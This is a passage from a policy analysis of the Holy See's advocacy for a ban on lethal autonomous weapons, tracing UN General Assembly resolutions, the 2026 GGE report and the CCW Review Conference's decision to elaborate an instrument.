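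This reply has force, but it goes too far if it requires a separate decision for every death in war. Soldiers who shell a wood full of enemy infantry do not decide about each man in it, and the law does not require them to. They decide where and when to fire, and at what kind of target. A commander could do the same with an autonomous weapon by confining it to a small area for a short time. The argument is therefore strong against a drone that roams for hours over a changing scene, but much weaker against one under tight limits.

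That fits the ban the mission was quoting, which concerned weapons without human control, but does not support a ban on autonomy as such. Belgium drew a similar conclusion on 24 October 2025 when it asked for human accountability in the development, deployment and use of autonomous weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). The Holy See had taken a position close to Belgium's on 22 May 2025, in a statement on protecting civilians, when it called meaningful human control a matter of both legal accountability and moral responsibility.

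### The argument from public conscience

The mission's other reason in 2023 was that LAWS "violate the dictates of public conscience". The words come from the Martens Clause. In New York the mission did not name the clause, and lawyers disagree about what it can do. There are roughly three positions:

- The clause is a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties have gaps. It then bans nothing new.
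- It guides the interpretation of other rules, so that a doubtful case should go in favour of humanity.
- It is a source of law in its own right, and a weapon that offends the public conscience is already illegal.

The mission's sentence would settle the question only if the third position, the most contested, were correct. In 1996 the International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its opinion on nuclear weapons, yet it could not say whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Since the clause did not settle the legality of nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to settle that of LAWS. The Holy See's request for a treaty also suggests that the public conscience has not already outlawed these weapons, because a treaty would then be needed mainly to confirm and enforce the ban. The argument is stronger as a reason to make new law than as a description of existing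 law.

It also needs evidence of what the public thinks. Balestrero cited an April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, and others like it, as signs of a growing "conscience publique". These conferences are weak evidence because most people who attend them are diplomats, experts and campaigners who already care about the subject, and a government opposed to a treaty could hold its own conference.

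Speeches by governments are somewhat better evidence, since governments answer to more people. At the meeting on 24 October 2025, El Salvador wanted to preserve meaningful human control, Algeria and Zimbabwe supported a binding instrument, and Senegal wanted rules to keep every weapon subject to principles of responsibility and humanity. But Zimbabwe spoke of regulating LAWS, and Russia and Singapore mainly defended the talks in Geneva as the right place to discuss them. These states share a wish for human control and some kind of rules, but not a settled belief that LAWS are intolerable.

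The mission may have seen the weakness, because it did not repeat the claim about public conscience in October 2025.

### The comparison with landmines

On 24 October 2025 the mission instead compared LAWS with landmines. Some states had recently withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The Holy See objected that mines are incompatible with the principles of humanity and international law because anyone, especially innocent civilians, can set them off by accident. It said "the same concern" applies to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

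Mines and autonomous weapons can both kill a person without anyone deciding at that moment that this person should die. A soldier buries a mine and leaves, and weeks later it kills whoever steps on it. A drone can do the same hours after someone launches it.

Mines and autonomous weapons also differ in ways that weaken the comparison. A pressure plate cannot distinguish a child from a soldier, while a camera with good software sometimes can. Mines also remain dangerous long after they are laid, unlike a drone with an hour of battery. Azerbaijan told the same meeting that mines had killed or seriously injured 410 of its citizens since November 2020, after its war had ended, in a country with an estimated 1.5 million mines. However, a drone can search for people, while a mine stays where a soldier put it and can be fenced off.

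The Ottawa Convention supports a better argument than the one the Holy See made. The treaty bans mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, with no exception for a mine that could recognize a uniform. It does not cover a mine that a soldier detonates by remote command after looking at who is there. States that joined the treaty have therefore already accepted, for one weapon, that it matters whether a soldier or the victim triggers the explosion.

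The Mine Ban Treaty does not ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles, so it is a model for the ban on autonomous weapons that target people that the mission proposed in 2022. It is a weaker model for banning every weapon without meaningful human control, including those that attack tanks or rockets. The withdrawals that prompted the Holy See's remark suggest that governments may also leave a treaty on LAWS once they think they need the weapons it bans.

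## The General Assembly resolutions and the 2026 deadline

While the Holy See was asking for a treaty by 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems, in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. None of them bans the weapons or starts treaty negotiations. The Holy See could not vote on the resolutions because it is an observer, and its First Committee statements from those three years do not mention them.

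### What the Assembly asked for

The First Committee approved the first draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems on 1 November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt told the meeting that an algorithm must never fully control decisions to kill or harm people, which is close to the Holy See's view. The General Assembly adopted the text on 22 December as resolution 78/241. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, which he did in document A/79/88. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the following year (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

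In the second resolution, 79/62 of 2 December 2024, the Assembly called for informal talks in New York in 2025, open to all member states and nongovernmental organizations. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reported that Stop Killer Robots considered this a "small step" and regretted that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating a treaty.

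The General Assembly's third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (80/57, 1 December 2025), went somewhat further. The Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to work, "with a view to future negotiations", towards completing a set of "elements for an instrument", meaning agreed points from which diplomats could later draft a text. It noted that Guterres had called for negotiations on a binding instrument, but did not make that call itself or mention his 2026 deadline.

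The 2025 resolution also reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. A government that accepts the Holy See's 2022 argument that autonomous weapons can never comply could read this as a ban on them, but the Assembly did not adopt that argument. In the same preamble, it recognized that new technologies could help protect civilians better in certain circumstances, which is closer to Arkin's position than to the Holy See's.

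| Year | First Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly vote | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Approved 1 November | 152 in favour | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | See below | CCW parties to move to negotiations |

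The 2023 Assembly figure comes from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2025 committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Small changes in these totals are weak evidence of changes in opinion. In 2024, for example, five states that had not voted yes in the committee, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the Assembly a month later.

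### Why some governments objected

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the six states that voted against the 2025 resolution: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Seven states abstained: China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

On 6 November 2025, Russia told the First Committee why it opposed a separate resolution on military uses of AI, and much of its reasoning would also apply to LAWS. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), it objected to exaggerating the risks of AI and argued that AI in weapons could make errors and miscalculations less likely. It also complained that the text promoted a Western idea of "responsible use" with criteria not found in IHL. Belarus, which abstained on that resolution, wanted states to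 keep to existing bodies such as the GGE.

The United States made a fuller case against a treaty in a working paper of 4 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarized its arguments:

- States can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice change.
- They can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification.
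- Autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.
- Nobody has shown that LAWS need new legal limits.

The first two points are true of non-binding documents in general, but a government can also abandon such a document more easily, and may want to just when a war makes the weapon useful. The last point is weaker, because IHL does not specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that chooses targets for several hours. Governments that want a treaty want it partly to settle this.

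Some governments that had not said they wanted to build such weapons also hesitated to support legally binding rules. Japan told the UN in May 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding provisions and wanted the states with the most advanced technology to help make those rules.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

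The talks the Assembly requested took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the Holy See as a speaker on humanitarian considerations on the first day and ethical considerations on the second. The Holy See did not speak in the sessions on law, security or technology, although its 2022 and 2023 statements included legal claims.

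None of the six states that would vote against the resolution that December spoke in either of the Holy See's two sessions, so the governments it most needed to persuade did not publicly answer its moral case there. Russia, Israel and the United States had spoken after the briefing by the GGE's chair, and Russia also spoke in the session on law. The other governments in the session on ethics were San Marino, Mexico, Costa Rica, Austria, Ireland, El Salvador, Brazil, Chile and Switzerland.

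Russia later dismissed the consultations as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. Only nine member states spoke in the session on ethics, which gives this complaint some support. Russia was not one of them, though it could have broadened participation by speaking.

### From the encyclical to the October vote

At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, the Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium. Caccia left for Washington in March, and his successor in New York, Archbishop Christophe El-Kassis, arrived in July.

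Between those two changes, in May, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. It includes an appeal to stop the technological arms race, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). It gave Holy See diplomats a text by the reigning pope that dealt with the technology itself.

In early September the GGE agreed on its final report in Geneva. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced a consensus of 128 states. The GGE's report describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that can kill. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides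 on the specific target and the timing, so a missile that a commander sends at a particular bridge at a particular hour would not count.

The GGE's description of LAWS is wider than the Holy See's definition. An anti-missile battery that fires by itself while its crew watches could count as a LAWS under the GGE's description if its missiles can kill someone, but not under the Holy See's definition, because the crew supervises it.

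The report does not propose to ban such systems as a class. 日本時事新聞 listed the measures it sets out for complying with IHL:

- Armies should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation.
- They should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible.
- They should guard against biased data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

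A drone that searches a whole town for six hours would fit badly with the second measure, while one that patrols an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes might satisfy all four. The ICRC objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It wanted negotiators to take up bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but did not get into the final text.

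On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to proceed to negotiating an instrument on LAWS. This was more than it had asked for in any earlier year. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The draft still needed the approval of the full Assembly, which had adopted the three earlier resolutions in December. Even if approved, it would not start negotiations, because CCW parties have to agree to them by consensus.

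### Leo's appeal and the November working paper

Pope Leo made his own appeal the next day, at a meeting on the future of AI organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called for AI to be "disarmed" and urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards banning LAWS. He warned that a person on a target list may become a mere data point.

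In the same address, Leo rejected legal personhood for AI systems because it could hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". This adds practical support to the Holy See's earlier argument from responsibility. If a court could treat the drone that killed the shepherd as a legal person, the officer who launched it and the company that built it could each blame the drone. Leo also thought the world already knew many of the ethical principles it needed but lacked effective international bodies to apply them.

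The Holy See made a detailed proposal to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, in working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. According to InfoVaticana, which relied on a Vatican News summary, states would begin an immediate moratorium while they negotiated, and then conclude a binding instrument. The instrument would ban systems that select people as targets or could cause casualties by accident, and regulate the rest.

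The paper again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for regulation of other autonomous weapons, two demands that the First Committee statements of 2023 to 2025 had left out. Together, the demands would outlaw an autonomous drone that targets soldiers but allow a battery that fires at rockets, subject to rules not yet written.

The ban on systems that could cause casualties by accident is harder to apply, because almost any weapon can do that, including a rifle or an air-defence battery whose interceptor falls on a house. Taken literally, this part of the ban would leave very little to regulate. The Holy See probably had in mind weapons that strike people nobody meant to attack, as landmines do, or weapons that behave unpredictably. The ICRC's wording would have made this clearer.

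The paper's main argument was that distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. This is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction, because telling a tank from an ambulance is mostly a matter of recognition, which software may come to do well.

The paper also repeated the 2021 proposal for an international organization for AI. It did not question whether armed defence can be lawful, though Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia that same week that the pope considered just war theory outdated. The omission was prudent, since a general argument against fighting would have persuaded few defence ministries in a forum on the law of war.

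### What the Review Conference decided

The conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". But Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen interviewed. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

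Governments had arrived with very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within about a year and argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes as they went along. The United States wanted five years for a document that would bind nobody. 日本時事新聞 compared these proposals with the outcome:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
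|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

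After overnight talks that ended on 21 November, the parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said that the text avoids the word "negotiate" and that the parties dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The group will study how existing IHL applies to LAWS and whether states need to develop it. It will then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

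The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only required the group to draw up elements. Its members will now write a text, and the work may look much like negotiation, with delegates arguing over clauses and deadlines. But they have not agreed that the text will bind anyone. A government can spend two years weakening it and still refuse to make it a protocol, and because the group decides by consensus, one refusal would be enough to block it.

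States therefore have no mandate to negotiate a treaty and will not conclude one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

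### Should supporters of a treaty leave the CCW?

The main reason to stay with the CCW is that it includes the states whose weapons matter most. If Japan joined a treaty that Russia, China and North Korea rejected, it would have to give up certain drones while its neighbours could go on building them. 日本時事新聞 used this argument to defend Japan's preference for consensus. Supporters of the CCW can also argue that it is producing results, since the GGE agreed on a text in September and the conference then gave it a stronger mandate.

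But a CCW protocol adopted by consensus binds only the states that accept it, and only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had accepted the one on blinding lasers by May 2026. The United States or Russia could insist on a weaker text and then decline to join. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blamed the consensus rule for the lack of progress since 2014 and accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using it to block negotiations.

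Delay also risks letting autonomous weapons spread. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in November 2026 that they could soon become widely accessible. In 2014, Tomasi had wanted states to prevent that spread.

Supporters of a treaty have at least three ways around the veto, one of which is in the convention itself. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that under Article 8 any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. There may be enough votes for this. At most 30 UN members did not vote for the First Committee's draft in October, so well over 65 parties to the CCW must have voted for it. However, some of them may have supported negotiations only because they expected them to proceed by consensus. A majority that convened the conference would also have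 to settle how the conference would adopt a text.

The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. So far it has sent the subject back to the CCW each time, although it has the votes to start negotiations itself. Finally, willing states could negotiate among themselves, as they did in the "Oslo Process" that led to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Rauf thought that whether they do so for LAWS would depend on what the GGE produces in 2027 and 2028 and on their political will to change forum.

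The choice between waiting for consensus and negotiating a treaty among willing states depends largely on whether the reluctant powers would ever join a binding protocol. The American proposal of November 2026 suggests that the United States will not join one soon, which makes waiting less attractive. A treaty among willing states would not cover Russian or American weapons at first, but it could settle how much human control the law requires of its members, which the GGE's mandate does not guarantee.
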